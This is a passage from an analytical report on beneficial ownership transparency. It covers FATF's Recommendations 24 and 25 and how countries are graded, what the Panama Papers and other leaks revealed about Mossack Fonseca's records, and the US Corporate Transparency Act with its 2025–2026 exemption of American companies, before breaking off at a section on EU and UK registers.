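Countries need ownership information to apply the definition. Recommendation 24, which covers companies and other legal persons, previously let countries choose among several ways of obtaining it, including relying on what companies or banks already held. FATF tightened the recommendation in March 2022, and countries must now combine several sources.

Each company must find out who its beneficial owners are, keep the information and give it to the authorities on request. A public body must also hold the information, in an ownership register (a government database of companies' declared beneficial owners) or elsewhere, such as at a tax authority. A country may use another mechanism instead of a public body if it gives the authorities equally efficient access. Countries must supplement these sources with others where necessary, including the customer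 files of banks and other gatekeepers. FATF does not require countries to open the register to the public.

In principle, the sources can be checked against one another. If Elm Court tells the register that the lawyer owns it, but the bank's file names the client, the difference should prompt questions. The check fails if the bank copies the register, or if both rely on a form that the lawyer filled in. A company is also poorly placed to investigate its own owner. Elm Court's director can ask Halcyon for a name, but the client may control the answer.

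For this reason Recommendation 24 also requires the information to be adequate, accurate and up to date. Information is adequate if it identifies the beneficial owner and how they own or control the company, for example through a chain of shareholdings or a power of attorney. To ensure it is accurate, someone must verify it against reliable and independent documents or data, and check more closely where the risk is higher. It is up to date if it is as current as possible, and FATF suggests a month as a reasonable time for recording a change.

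Verifying the beneficial owner is the most demanding part. A registry can check fairly easily that a passport is genuine, but checking that its holder really owns the company is much harder, because a nominee can also present a genuine passport.

Recommendation 24 therefore deals with nominees separately. A country can require nominee shareholders and directors to tell the company and the relevant registry that they are nominees and who instructs them. It can instead license nominees, record their status publicly and require them to keep the name of the person who instructs them, which the authorities can demand. Or it can enforce a ban on nominees. Under the first option, the lawyer in the flat example would have to name the client. A licensed professional with a business to lose might comply, but a friend or relative who lends a name informally may not know the rule exists.

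Countries must also stop companies from issuing new bearer shares and require existing ones to be converted into registered shares or placed with a regulated custodian within a reasonable time. Until then, holders must identify themselves to the company before they can exercise their rights. These rules do more than the nominee rules to make it harder for owners to hide, because holding the certificate is no longer enough to control the company. An owner can still hide by registering the shares in a nominee's name.

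Since the 2022 revision, a country must also ensure access to information about foreign companies that pose a risk of money laundering and have a sufficient link to the country, such as owning property there. If Halcyon had bought the flat directly, the country where the flat is located could not have relied solely on Halcyon's home registry.

### Why trusts have a different test

Recommendation 25, which FATF revised in February 2023, covers trusts and similar arrangements. Ownership percentages do not work well for trusts because a trust has no shares, and the person with the most influence may have no right to any of its money. FATF therefore counts the settlor, the trustee, any protector, and the beneficiaries as beneficial owners because of their roles, along with anyone else who exercises ultimate effective control over the trust.

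Suppose Ana puts £2 million into a trust for her three children, appoints a professional trustee, and makes a friend the protector. All six people are beneficial owners, however much each child is due to receive. If the trust deed names a group such as "my grandchildren", the trustee must know enough about the group to identify its members when they receive money or use their rights. If the trustee is a company, its own beneficial owners must be identified too.

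This produces more names than the company test, including some people with no power over the assets, but an investigator does not have to decide at the start which of the six is really in charge. It would also have covered a settlor such as Diepreye Alamieyeseigha, who claimed to hold a bank account only as a trustee for his family.

The trustee remains the main source of the information. Countries must require trustees who live or run trusts there to collect these details and keep them up to date. When trustees open a bank account, they must also tell the bank that they are acting for a trust. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership and Transparency of Legal Arrangements* (2024) explains how governments and businesses should apply the revised rules. Unlike Recommendation 24, Recommendation 25 does not require a register or an equivalent. A country can use one, but it may also rely on tax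 authorities, trustees and other professionals.

### How FATF grades countries

FATF and nine regional bodies send teams of assessors to evaluate countries, a process called mutual evaluation. Each team studies the country's law, visits the country and writes a report. The member countries discuss the report before adopting its grades.

The assessors grade each country on technical compliance and effectiveness. For technical compliance, they rate its laws and regulations against each of the 40 Recommendations as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For effectiveness, they rate how well its system achieves each of 11 intended results as high, substantial, moderate or low. One of these results, Immediate Outcome 5, is that criminals cannot misuse companies and trusts, and that the authorities can obtain ownership information without obstacles. A country with a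 well-drafted law and an empty register could therefore be largely compliant with Recommendation 24 but get a low grade on Immediate Outcome 5.

Grading compliance and effectiveness separately is useful because compliance grades barely predicted how formation agents behaved in the shell company experiments. Effectiveness grades come closer to measuring whether the rules work in practice, although they too depend on the assessors' judgement and on what officials and businesses show them during a visit.

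A country with poor results faces mostly indirect consequences. It goes into "enhanced follow-up", which means reporting back to FATF more often. FATF also publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks elsewhere may become more cautious about doing business with them.

The *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (FATF, 2022) collected the results for the 120 jurisdictions evaluated since 2013. On average, 52% had adequate laws on the ownership of companies and trusts, but only 9%, or about 11 jurisdictions, were substantially effective at preventing companies and trusts from being misused. By comparison, 76% of countries had satisfactorily put the 40 Recommendations as a whole into law, so company and trust ownership was a weak area in law as well as in practice.

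The gap between 52% and 9% somewhat overstates how far practice lagged behind the law. FATF updated the legal grades when a country later improved its laws, but took the effectiveness grades from the original evaluations, some of which were years old. A country could get credit for a good law passed in 2019 without any new assessment of whether the law worked. Still, the delay in grading probably doesn't explain most of such a large gap.

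FATF looked more closely at 59 of the evaluations, and the results partly support its decision to make countries combine sources. Every country with a substantial grade on Immediate Outcome 5 drew ownership information from more than one source, compared with 69% of those graded moderate and 52% of those graded low. But 84% of the countries that used several sources received a moderate or low grade. Some of the better performers had ownership registers, while others relied on notaries or stronger enforcement. With so few successful countries, the comparison cannot show which of these measures led to better grades.

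The evaluations also showed where the earlier rules had failed. About two-thirds of the 59 countries allowed nominees, but only 38% of FATF members and 34% of the other countries allowed them with adequate safeguards. Controls on bearer shares were more common. Among the countries that still permitted such shares, 88% of FATF members and 53% of the others had taken measures against misuse. Penalties were often weak because nobody applied them, a problem noted in 57% of the reports on FATF members and 73% of the rest.

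Gatekeepers had a similar record. On average, 97% of FATF members and 84% of other countries had adequate rules on customer due diligence and record-keeping. But 97% of the 120 assessed countries received low or moderate grades for how well private businesses prevented money laundering and terrorist financing. In the 59-country sample, banks reported suspicious transactions in line with the country's risks in 72% of countries, while businesses that set up companies and trusts did so in only 6%. FATF's rules depend on these businesses to notice nominees and implausible owners, but the businesses were among the least likely to report them.

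### Results under the tougher rules

The 2022 figures describe performance under the old versions of Recommendations 24 and 25. FATF has since begun a new round of evaluations, with a shorter cycle and more attention to results, and published the first reports in December 2025. It also rewrote the assessors' instructions to match the revised ownership rules. FATF's *5th Round Methodology Revisions to R.24/R.25 and IO.5 on Beneficial Ownership* (2023) considers how to stop a single fault from lowering a country's marks several times. If a register contains inaccurate names, for example, assessors could penalise the country under the rule on accuracy and again under every other rule that relies on the register.

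The early results do not suggest that the problem is close to solved. In 2026 Italy received a "moderate" grade for corporate transparency, which in FATF's terms means its system needs major improvements. The rules and the assessment method have both changed, so a moderate grade in this round is not directly comparable with one from the last round, and a country could have improved its system and still have the same grade. FATF's members adopted evaluations of Canada and Türkiye in June 2026, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Finance.

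The United States did worse. FATF gave it a "low" grade for transparency and beneficial ownership and placed it in enhanced follow-up (Pycraft, 2026, *FATF US evaluation 2026*). FATF and its Asia-Pacific and Caribbean regional bodies, which carried out the evaluation together, concluded that the country was falling short in combating money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation (Appel, 2026, *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*). They also identified weak regulation of professionals outside the financial sector as a vulnerability (PYMNTS, 2026, *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps*). The poor performance of American formation agents in the shell company experiments is consistent with this.

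FATF (2026) graded the United States as it stood during a visit in March 2026. An interim rule from March 2025 had already exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government, and the Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains. Only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and they need to name only their non-American owners.

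## What did the offshore leaks reveal?

Four large leaks between 2016 and 2021 let outsiders check how well formation agents, banks and trust companies knew the people behind their customers. The most detailed evidence concerns the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca, which could not name the owners of most of its companies. All four leaks came before FATF tightened its rules in 2022 and 2023, so they are evidence about the older rules.

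### What leaked, and from whom

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which brings together reporters from many countries to work on the same documents, coordinated the reporting on all four. ICIJ (2016) and its partners published the Panama Papers in April 2016, after a confidential source gave the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung 11.5 million records. These were Mossack Fonseca's internal files from 1977 to 2015, covering 214,488 companies and other entities. They revealed a gap in customer checks, because the firm sold companies through banks, lawyers and accountants and often relied on them to know who the owner was.

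Most of the Paradise Papers, published in 2017, came from Appleby, an offshore law firm founded in Bermuda. Its clients included multinational companies, and many of the arrangements in its files were lawful, but voters and shareholders had no way of seeing them. The FinCEN Files of 2020 were more than 2,100 reports in which banks had told the US Treasury about suspicious transactions. Banks often kept moving money for customers they had reported, including shell companies whose owners they could not identify. The Pandora Papers of 2021 came from 14 businesses that set up companies and trusts. They drew attention to the secrecy of trusts in American states such as South Dakota and, U4 notes, exposed offshore accounts belonging to more than 30 world leaders.

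### Did Mossack Fonseca know who owned its companies?

Mossack Fonseca usually did not know who really owned the companies it handled. In 2015 it audited its Seychelles business and found that it knew the real owners of only 204 of 14,086 companies. The other figures come from a further leak of its records from 2016 and 2017, described in ICIJ's *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Firm's Chaotic Scramble to Identify Clients*. They date from two months after the firm discovered that somebody had copied its files.

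| Where the companies were | Number of companies | Share with no known owner |
|---|---|---|
| Seychelles (2015) | 14,086 incorporated | 98.6% |
| British Virgin Islands (2016) | 28,500 active | more than 70% |
| Panama (2016) | 10,500 active | 75% |

The Seychelles figure seems to include closed companies, so it may make the firm's knowledge of who owned its active companies look worse than it was. But even if all 204 known owners belonged to the 5,379 companies the firm had active there in April 2016, it would have known the owners of less than 4% of them.

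Mossack Fonseca's lawyer told reporters that the firm's clients were the lawyers, bankers and accountants who ordered the companies, and that the firm "always" knew what the law required it to know about owners. *Panama Papers: Mossack Fonseca was unable to identify company owners*, an account of the BBC's reporting, explains that British Virgin Islands law then let formation agents rely on intermediaries to check owners' identities. The defence therefore has some merit, since a missing name in the firm's files was not always a breach.

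This arrangement works only if the intermediary can supply the owner's name on request, and in 2016 the firm began requesting names. A Swiss adviser who acted for 80 of its companies replied that one client had disappeared and she could no longer find him. A Florida lawyer complained that repeated requests for identity papers made everyone look like amateurs. One of the firm's directors wrote that its reliance on certain third parties "could be considered a breach" of Seychelles law. The Seychelles authorities later found that the firm's office there had violated six anti-money-laundering laws and regulations.

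These records also help explain a puzzle in the shell company experiments, where formation agents in tax havens were the most likely to ask for identification. The invented consultants wrote to agents directly, as end customers, whereas Mossack Fonseca rarely dealt with end customers and worked with more than 14,000 intermediaries. A formation agent that would ask a stranger for a passport might not ask a familiar bank for any documents. A payment company could end up in the same position if it offered accounts for AI agents through resellers and left the resellers to identify the operators.

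Sometimes the firm protected a client despite signs of crime that it knew about. In 1985 it set up a Panamanian company called Feberion for a network that included Gordon Parry, who laundered the proceeds of a gold robbery at Heathrow airport. In a 1986 memo, the firm's co-founder Jürgen Mossack wrote that Feberion was apparently managing money from the theft. When British police obtained the two certificates that controlled the company, the firm arranged for Feberion to issue 98 new shares, which appears to have taken control away from the police. The firm denied shielding the money.

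The firm also regularly offered to backdate documents, and in 2007 its staff discussed charging $8.75 for each month of backdating. During the 2016 scramble, according to its internal emails, it suggested that a Uruguayan accountant handwrite and backdate a company ownership document. He refused, and reportedly warned that a handwriting expert would easily expose it. An ownership file that looks complete may therefore have been created recently, and an inspector who only checks whether it contains a name will not notice.

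### From a painting to its owner

One case from the Panama Papers shows which documents were needed to trace an asset to a person. In 1939 Oscar Stettiner, a Jewish art dealer, fled Paris and left his stock behind. His heirs say it included Amedeo Modigliani's *Seated Man with a Cane*. An administrator appointed under the Nazi occupation sold the painting. In 1996 a Panamanian company, International Art Center, bought it at Christie's in London for $3.2 million.

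Stettiner's grandson sued the Nahmads, a family of art dealers, for the return of the painting in 2011. They answered that it belonged to International Art Center, a company in Panama. In 2015 a New York judge dismissed the case, partly because the grandson had served the court papers at the Nahmad gallery in New York instead of on the company in Panama.

The table lists the links in order, based on court exhibits described in Center for Art Law's *Case Review* and leaked files described in ICIJ's *The Art of Secrecy* (2016). The last column assumes that Panama had an ownership register at the time and that the company reported truthfully to it.

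| Link | Document | Who held it | Would an ownership register have held it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting to company | Sotheby's 2008 catalogue, naming International Art Center as owner | Published | No |
| Painting to the Nahmad gallery | Two Sotheby's letters from 2010, treating the gallery as the seller's side | Sotheby's, until a subpoena in 2016 | No |
| Company to its official record | Entry in Panama's company registry | The registry | No, an ordinary company register holds this |
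| Company to Giuseppe Nahmad | 1995 formation records and authority over the company's UBS account | Mossack Fonseca | His name as controller, but not the bank papers |
| Company to Giuseppe as shareholder | 2001 board resolution giving him 100 shares | Mossack Fonseca | His name and stake |
| Giuseppe to his brothers David and Ezra | 2008 reassignment of the shares, half to each | Mossack Fonseca | Their names and stakes |
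| Company to David alone | Minutes of a January 2014 board meeting | Mossack Fonseca | His name and 100% stake |

A register would thus have linked the company to David Nahmad without a leak. It would not have linked the painting to the company, because ownership registers do not list a company's assets. The heirs relied on an auction catalogue for that link, and might have had no way to establish it if the painting had been sold privately.

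The register's usefulness would also have depended on its rules. In 2009 Ezra split his half of the shares with his son. If he split it equally, each had exactly 25%, which meets some countries' ownership tests but not others. Before 2001 the company had bearer shares, so a register would have needed to record control of the bank account to identify anyone. The heirs were private claimants, so a register open only to the police and tax authorities would not have helped them directly.

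The leaked emails also show how little the people acting for the company needed to know about it. In February 2015, its lawyer in New York had to ask who was authorised to sign for it. Mossack Fonseca's nominee directors in Panama then signed the court papers, charging $32.10 for one document.

After the leak, Geneva prosecutors found the painting in the city's freeport, a tax-free warehouse complex, as The Art Newspaper's *Panama papers shed light on the art owners prefer to hide offshore* (2016) reported. A New York court ordered its return to Stettiner's estate in a decision filed on 3 April 2026, ten years after ICIJ published the Panama Papers. The leak established who was behind International Art Center, but the estate still had to prove that Stettiner had owned the painting. According to ICIJ's *Judge orders Nazi-looted Modigliani linked to Panama Papers be returned to heirs*, the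 judge cited a 1946 French court decision as support for his ownership. David Nahmad's lawyer had said in 2016 that it was "irrelevant" who owned the company. He was right that this could not settle who owned the painting, but his clients had argued for years that the company owned it.

### What was secrecy worth to listed companies?

The Panama Papers also gave economists a rare chance to estimate the monetary value of secrecy. In *The Value of Offshore Secrets*, O'Donovan, Wagner and Zeume (2016) searched the leaked data for the names of subsidiaries and directors of about 23,500 publicly traded companies. They linked 338 of the companies to Mossack Fonseca's offshore vehicles. They then ran an event study, which compares the share prices of affected and unaffected firms around the time of a news event.

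A 2017 draft of the study used three dates: 3 April 2016, when the first stories appeared; 26 April, when ICIJ announced that it would publish a database; and 9 May, when it did. It compared firms with others in the same country and industry.

Whether a firm's share price rises or falls after exposure can show whether secrecy helped or harmed its shareholders. If the firm used a hidden company to pay bribes or avoid tax, shareholders may have profited, and exposure should lower the price. If managers used the hidden company to steal from the firm, exposure should raise it.

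The exposed firms lost 0.9% of their value relative to others, or $174 billion in total. Firms that did business in countries seen as corrupt lost more, as did firms that avoided more tax. Poorly governed firms, where managers could steal more easily, did better than the rest. After the leak, the exposed firms avoided less tax, and their sales in countries seen as corrupt fell by 5% to 6% relative to other firms'. General alarm about tax havens doesn't seem to explain the losses, because firms with publicly known subsidiaries in havens but no link to the leak lost less value.

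The study is good evidence that investors expected exposure to be expensive, but weaker evidence of what the secrecy had been worth. Nielsen (2017), who discussed the draft at a conference, distinguished between the loss caused by exposure and the value of having the secret. A share price can fall because investors expect fines and legal bills, even if the hidden company never earned the firm anything. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that fines might explain some of the fall, but point to the later drop in sales and tax avoidance as a sign that the firms also lost future income.

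The matching is another weakness, because a director's name in the leaked files might reflect the director's private affairs rather than the firm's. The results also changed with the list of firms. In the 2017 draft, O'Donovan and colleagues used 397 firms and found a fall of 0.7% and a loss of $135 billion. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than its size.

The study also estimates that at least one in seven listed firms has a secret offshore vehicle. The 338 firms were 1.44% of the sample, and Mossack Fonseca had between 5% and 10% of the world market for shell companies. If other agents had similar customers, 14.4% of listed firms would have such a vehicle based on a 10% market share, or 28.8% based on a 5% share. Both figures assume that no firm used more than one agent; if some did, the true percentage of firms is lower.

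### Why leaks cannot replace a register

The leaks cannot show what share of offshore companies serve a criminal purpose, and neither can the known corruption cases in *The Puppet Masters*. Mossack Fonseca was one agent among many, and its files became public because a source had access to them. The count of its missing ownership records covers whole groups of companies, so it does not depend on which stories journalists chose to tell. However, other agents may have kept better or worse files.

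Even careful organisations have overstated what the files contain. U4 and Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) both write that more than 140 public officials used over 214,000 offshore entities. ICIJ counted 140 politicians and officials, but 214,000 is the total number of entities for all of Mossack Fonseca's customers.

Many of those customers had done nothing wrong. The actor Jackie Chan had at least six companies through the firm, and ICIJ found no evidence that he used them improperly. ICIJ tells users of its public database that offshore companies and trusts have legitimate uses. The database includes the real owners' names only "when available" (ICIJ, 2016), so even the 11.5 million leaked records did not reveal owners whom the firm had never recorded.

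Leaks have led to enforcement. ICIJ counted 150 official and company inquiries in 79 countries in the nine months after the Panama Papers came out. German tax authorities had already bought a smaller set of Mossack Fonseca's files from a whistleblower, which led to raids in early 2015. But authorities cannot choose when the next leak happens or whose records it contains, and clients can move in the meantime. After 2016, some of the firm's clients went to other agents in places such as Guernsey and Cyprus.

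Leaked files can also be hard to use in court. Wikipedia's *Panama papers* article records that in June 2024 a judge in Panama acquitted the firm's founders and former employees, citing insufficient evidence and problems with the chain of custody, the record of who had handled the evidence. Ten years after the leak, one of the firm's most senior former employees was still awaiting trial in Germany, according to ICIJ (2026). Investigators can consult a register without waiting for a leak, as journalists did in the OpenLux investigation of companies in Luxembourg.

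## Why did the United States build an ownership database and then exempt its own companies?

The United States created an ownership register because people could form American companies without telling any government who owned them. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners, and filing began in January 2024. Fourteen months later, a new administration exempted all American companies, arguing that the reports cost small businesses too much for what investigators gained. The Act is still law, but it now applies to fewer than one in a thousand of the companies it once covered.

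### What companies had to report

The Act covered corporations, limited liability companies and similar entities created by filing a document with a state, as well as foreign companies registered to do business in a state. Most trusts fell outside it because people can usually create a trust without filing anything. Companies reported to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. FinCEN expected about 32.6 million companies to file.

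Congress exempted 23 kinds of business, many of them already regulated, such as banks, insurers and listed companies. It also exempted companies with more than 20 full-time American employees, more than $5 million in American sales and an office in the country. The duty to report owners therefore fell mostly on small firms. According to Fortune (2022), this was because shell companies tend to have few employees.

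FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022) required a company to name everyone who owned or controlled at least 25% of it and everyone who exercised "substantial control" over it. The second group included senior officers, anyone who could appoint or remove them, and anyone with substantial influence over important decisions. A company that had identified a large shareholder still had to report everyone in the second group. In the earlier example, the company would have had to report both Ana and her brother.

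The Act also barred companies from reporting a nominee as the owner, because someone who acted as a nominee, intermediary, custodian or agent for another person did not count as a beneficial owner. If Elm Court had been a Delaware company, it would have had to name the client instead of the lawyer. But FinCEN did not routinely check whether the people named were the real owners, so the rule depended mainly on fear of punishment. Anyone who wilfully failed to report, or lied, risked two years in prison, a $10,000 fine and a civil penalty of $500 a day, adjusted for inflation.

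Companies reported each owner's name, date of birth and address, along with the number and an image of a passport, driving licence or similar document. Companies formed from 2024 onwards also had to identify the person who filed their formation papers, which could lead an investigator to the formation agent. Companies had 30 days to report any change.

The public could never search the database. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Access and Safeguards* (2023) opened it to federal agencies working on national security, intelligence and law enforcement. State and local police needed a court's authorisation, and banks needed the customer's consent. Before FinCEN set these terms, 42 attorneys general asked it to give state, local and tribal authorities timely access without burdensome conditions, according to the Oklahoma Attorney General (2023).

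Few investigators got to use the data. Accounting Today's *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information* reports that FinCEN stopped processing one group of access requests in December 2024 because of lawsuits. It resumed in spring 2025 and was handling requests from 22 federal agencies that August, but largely stopped again in December.

### The constitutional challenge

The National Small Business Association sued in November 2022, before any company had to file. Opponents of the Act made two main constitutional arguments.

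One challenge to the Act concerned the limits of federal power. Congress can regulate commerce between states and with foreign countries, but the challengers argued that forming a company is not itself commerce, and that some companies never trade at all. States have traditionally decided how people form companies. Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026) reports that more than two dozen Republican attorneys general pressed this point in June 2026. Defenders of the Act replied that people form companies to do business, and that anonymous companies, taken together, affect commerce well beyond one state.

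The other argument relied on the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The Act made millions of people submit personal details to a law enforcement database even though nobody suspected them of anything. The Act's defenders compared this requirement to the many other government forms that businesses fill out with basic facts.

In March 2024 a federal judge in Alabama accepted the argument about federal power, but protected only the plaintiffs in that case. On 3 December, four weeks before the deadline for existing companies, a judge in Texas blocked the Act nationwide. Another Texas judge issued a similar order on 7 January 2025. The Supreme Court suspended the first Texas order later that month, and the second lapsed on 18 February, when FinCEN set a new deadline of 21 March. By then companies had been unsure for eleven weeks whether they had to file.

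In December 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit reversed the Alabama decision and rejected both arguments against the Act as a whole, according to Morrison Foerster. A person could still argue that the Act is unconstitutional as applied to their own circumstances. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports that the Supreme Court had declined to hear two challenges by early October 2026. The refusal left the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in place but did not endorse its reasoning.

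By this time the government was defending a law that it had mostly stopped applying. In April 2025 the Treasury told another appeals court that its new exemption weakened the case against the Act, because the remaining duties fell on foreign companies and Congress plainly has power over foreign commerce (Bloomberg Government, *Trump’s Corporate Transparency Act Rollback Jostles Legal Fights*, 2025). In 2026 the government urged the Supreme Court not to hear the small business group's case because the exemption might leave nothing to decide (MLex, *New rule may render Corporate Transparency Act case moot*). The group still wanted a ruling, and told the justices that without one a later administration could apply the Act to American companies again (Law360, *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*).

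### The Treasury's case for the exemption

The Treasury announced on 2 March 2025 that it would not enforce the Act against American citizens or companies, and an interim rule exempted them on 26 March. FinCEN announced a final rule on 11 August 2026 that made the exemption permanent, and the rule took effect three days later.

The United States exempted its own companies mainly because of the cost of reporting. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) estimates the labour cost of initial reports at $21.7 billion in the first year and $3.3 billion in each later year. Updates would add $1 billion in the first year and $2.3 billion in each later year. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses* puts the total for the first two years at nearly $30 billion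 and more than 150 million hours of work.

In 2022 Treasury officials called the burden small, at about $85 for a business with very simple ownership. The $21.7 billion total averages about $670 for each of 32.6 million companies, because FinCEN expected companies with more complicated ownership to pay far more. An owner who runs a shop alone would have paid much less than the average.

Companies had also spent much of the money needed to comply before the exemption took effect. They had submitted about 15 million reports before the interim rule. For companies that had already filed, the exemption could save only the cost of later updates.

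FinCEN had no similar figure for what investigators would lose. It wrote that it had been unable to do the necessary analysis and that its earlier estimates of the data's value were partly speculative. It accepted that the exemption could create risks of illicit finance, but noted that banks would still have to identify the owners of companies that open accounts. In U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the final rule relieved law-abiding owners "without compromising our national security". The National Federation of Independent Business, a small business lobby, called the rule a major win.

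### What supporters of the database feared losing

Supporters argued that American companies were too useful to criminals to leave out of the database. The studies of corruption cases and formation agents described earlier support this view. The Treasury's 2022 risk assessment listed the lack of timely ownership information as a key weakness. Ian Gary of the FACT Coalition, which campaigns for corporate transparency, told Fortune that the rule would protect small businesses as well as the financial system from anonymous shell companies.

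The database might not have worked. A criminal could lie to FinCEN as easily as to a state registry, although a false report would give prosecutors another charge to bring. So few agencies used the data that there was little evidence for supporters to show that it solved cases or for the Treasury to find that it did not.

The weakest part of the Treasury's reasoning is its distinction between American and foreign companies. FinCEN kept the reporting requirement for foreign companies because they "present heightened national security and illicit finance risks", and because the cost would not fall on Americans. But the rule classifies a company as American or foreign by where it was formed, so a corrupt official abroad who forms a company in Delaware does not have to report anything.

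FinCEN also cited the FATF and Egmont Group's finding that most of the shell company cases they studied involved a company from another country. But a Delaware company is foreign to an investigator in France or Kenya, so the finding could equally support collecting ownership information from American companies.

| Company and owner | Report under the 2022 rule | Report now |
|---|---|---|
| Formed in Delaware, American owner | Names the owner | None |
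| Formed in Delaware, foreign owner | Names the owner | None |
| Formed abroad and registered in Delaware, foreign owner | Names the owner | Names the owner |
| Formed abroad and registered in Delaware, American owner | Names the owner | Gives the company's details but no owner |
| Formed abroad and not registered in any state | None | None |

The table assumes that no other exemption applies. The exemption would also cover any AI-run company formed under the draft law proposed in Delaware.

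Estimates vary for how many companies must still report. Wiley Rein's *FinCEN Guts Corporate Transparency Act* gives FinCEN's 2025 figure of just under 12,000. Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* puts the number at about 20,000. Randall's *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* (2026) reports a newer FinCEN estimate of about 28,000. Even the highest figure is less than 0.1% of the original total.

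### Deleting the records

The final rule came with a plan to delete most of the data FinCEN had collected. FinCEN will search the database once and remove the records of American companies and of anyone it reasonably believes is a US person, for example because they gave a US passport or driving licence. It will not delete information that arrives after 10 February 2027.

The plan to remove records goes further than protecting Americans' privacy. Debevoise's *FinCEN Finalizes Narrowed Beneficial Ownership Reporting Regime* (2026) explains that FinCEN intends to identify every American company in the database and the owners associated with it. A foreign owner's record would therefore be removed too if the company was formed in the United States.

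On 27 October 2026, the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Oregon to stop both the exemption and the deletion. *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) argues that the files might contain evidence of unsolved crimes, and that FinCEN announced the deletion without asking for public comment. The plaintiffs include Delaware and Nevada, even though formation agents in both states did poorly in the shell company experiment.

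The Treasury and the states disagree about whether a clause in the Act permits the exemption. The clause lets the Treasury Secretary exempt "any entity or class of entities" after finding that their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to national security and law enforcement agencies. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree in writing. The Treasury can cite the clause's broad wording, and FinCEN wrote in 2025 that both officials had agreed. The states dispute that the Treasury properly consulted the two officials. They also argue that a power to make exceptions cannot extend to more than 99.9% of the companies Congress meant to cover, because exempting that many amounts to repealing the Act.

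FinCEN's earlier statements may help the states. In its 2023 rule on access, FinCEN wrote that the database would be "highly useful in combatting illicit finance" and the abuse of shell companies. An agency may change its position, but American courts expect it to give reasons, and FinCEN had no new measurement of the data's usefulness.

The states cite more specific language against the deletion. The Act requires FinCEN to keep ownership information for at least five years after a company terminates, and the states argue that an exempt company has not terminated. They add that federal law forbids agencies to destroy records without approval from the Archivist of the United States.

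According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, the lawsuit had not changed anyone's duties as of mid-November 2026, and it was unclear whether FinCEN had begun deleting records. Four senators had criticised the rule change, but Congress does not appear to have taken up the matter since the November elections.

Opponents of the database thus got most of what they wanted without persuading Congress to repeal the Act or an appeals court to strike it down. Congress had given one department both the power to exempt companies and custody of the records. A later administration could end the exemption by making another rule, as Debevoise notes, but it could not restore deleted records, so companies would have to file millions of reports again. A law that required the operators of AI agents to register could be reversed in the same way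 if it let officials exempt whole classes of agents. Congress could reduce that risk by writing the main categories into the law without an open-ended power to exempt them, though mistakes would then be harder to correct.

### Which checks remain

Foreign companies must still file within 30 days of registering to do business in a state, and the penalties have not changed. For American companies, the main remaining federal check is the customer due diligence rule, which FinCEN adopted in 2016. It requires banks and some other financial businesses to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a company that opens an account, plus one person with significant responsibility for managing the company. This control test is narrower than the Act's. If Ana's brother owned 30% and the company named its chief executive as the manager, the bank could meet the basic requirement without learning about Ana.

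The bank rule also leaves the names scattered among thousands of institutions. An investigator who has only a company's name must first find out where it banks, whereas one search of FinCEN's database could have identified the owner. A company that owns a house but has no American bank account may not appear in any bank's files.

Meanwhile, FinCEN has reduced how often banks must make these checks. Banks previously had to identify a company's owners each time it opened an account. Since 13 February 2026, they have had to do so only when the company opens its first account with them, when new facts cast doubt on earlier information, or when their own risk procedures require it. This saves paperwork for companies with several accounts, but a change of owner may go unnoticed for longer if nothing prompts the bank to ask.

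On 17 November FinCEN proposed making this relief part of the rule. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reports that the proposal would also confirm that banks may ask for more information about owners, and would specify what they must obtain about each one. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) says it would affect how often banks collect the information and what they ask about immigration status. Comments close on 19 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes expanded customer checks for financial firms* (2026).

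In 2024 FinCEN also wrote a rule for homes that companies and trusts acquire without a mortgage, where no lender checks the buyer. The rule, which built on local reporting orders, requires title companies and other professionals involved in a sale to report details of the transaction. It would have covered a purchase such as Elm Court's, but it is an uncertain substitute for the database. In *Flowers Title Companies, LLC v. Bessent*, a title company asked the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas to set the rule aside, arguing that FinCEN had exceeded its authority.

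States could collect the information themselves, but only New York has passed a law to do so. Its LLC Transparency Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers limited liability companies, a common form for small businesses and property holdings. New York tied the law's scope to the federal Act and FinCEN's regulations, so state officials have applied it only to companies formed outside the United States. If a court or a later administration brings American companies back under the federal rule, New York's law could expand to cover them too.

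## How do the EU and UK ownership registers work, and who may see them?

Anyone can search the British ownership register for free. In much of the EU, people outside government and the regulated professions must first show a "legitimate interest" in the information. A 2018 directive required EU countries to open their registers to everyone, but the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down that rule in 2022. A 2024 directive created a narrower right of access, but by July 2026, 18 of the 27 member countries had not reported that they had fully put it into law.

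### From restricted registers to public ones

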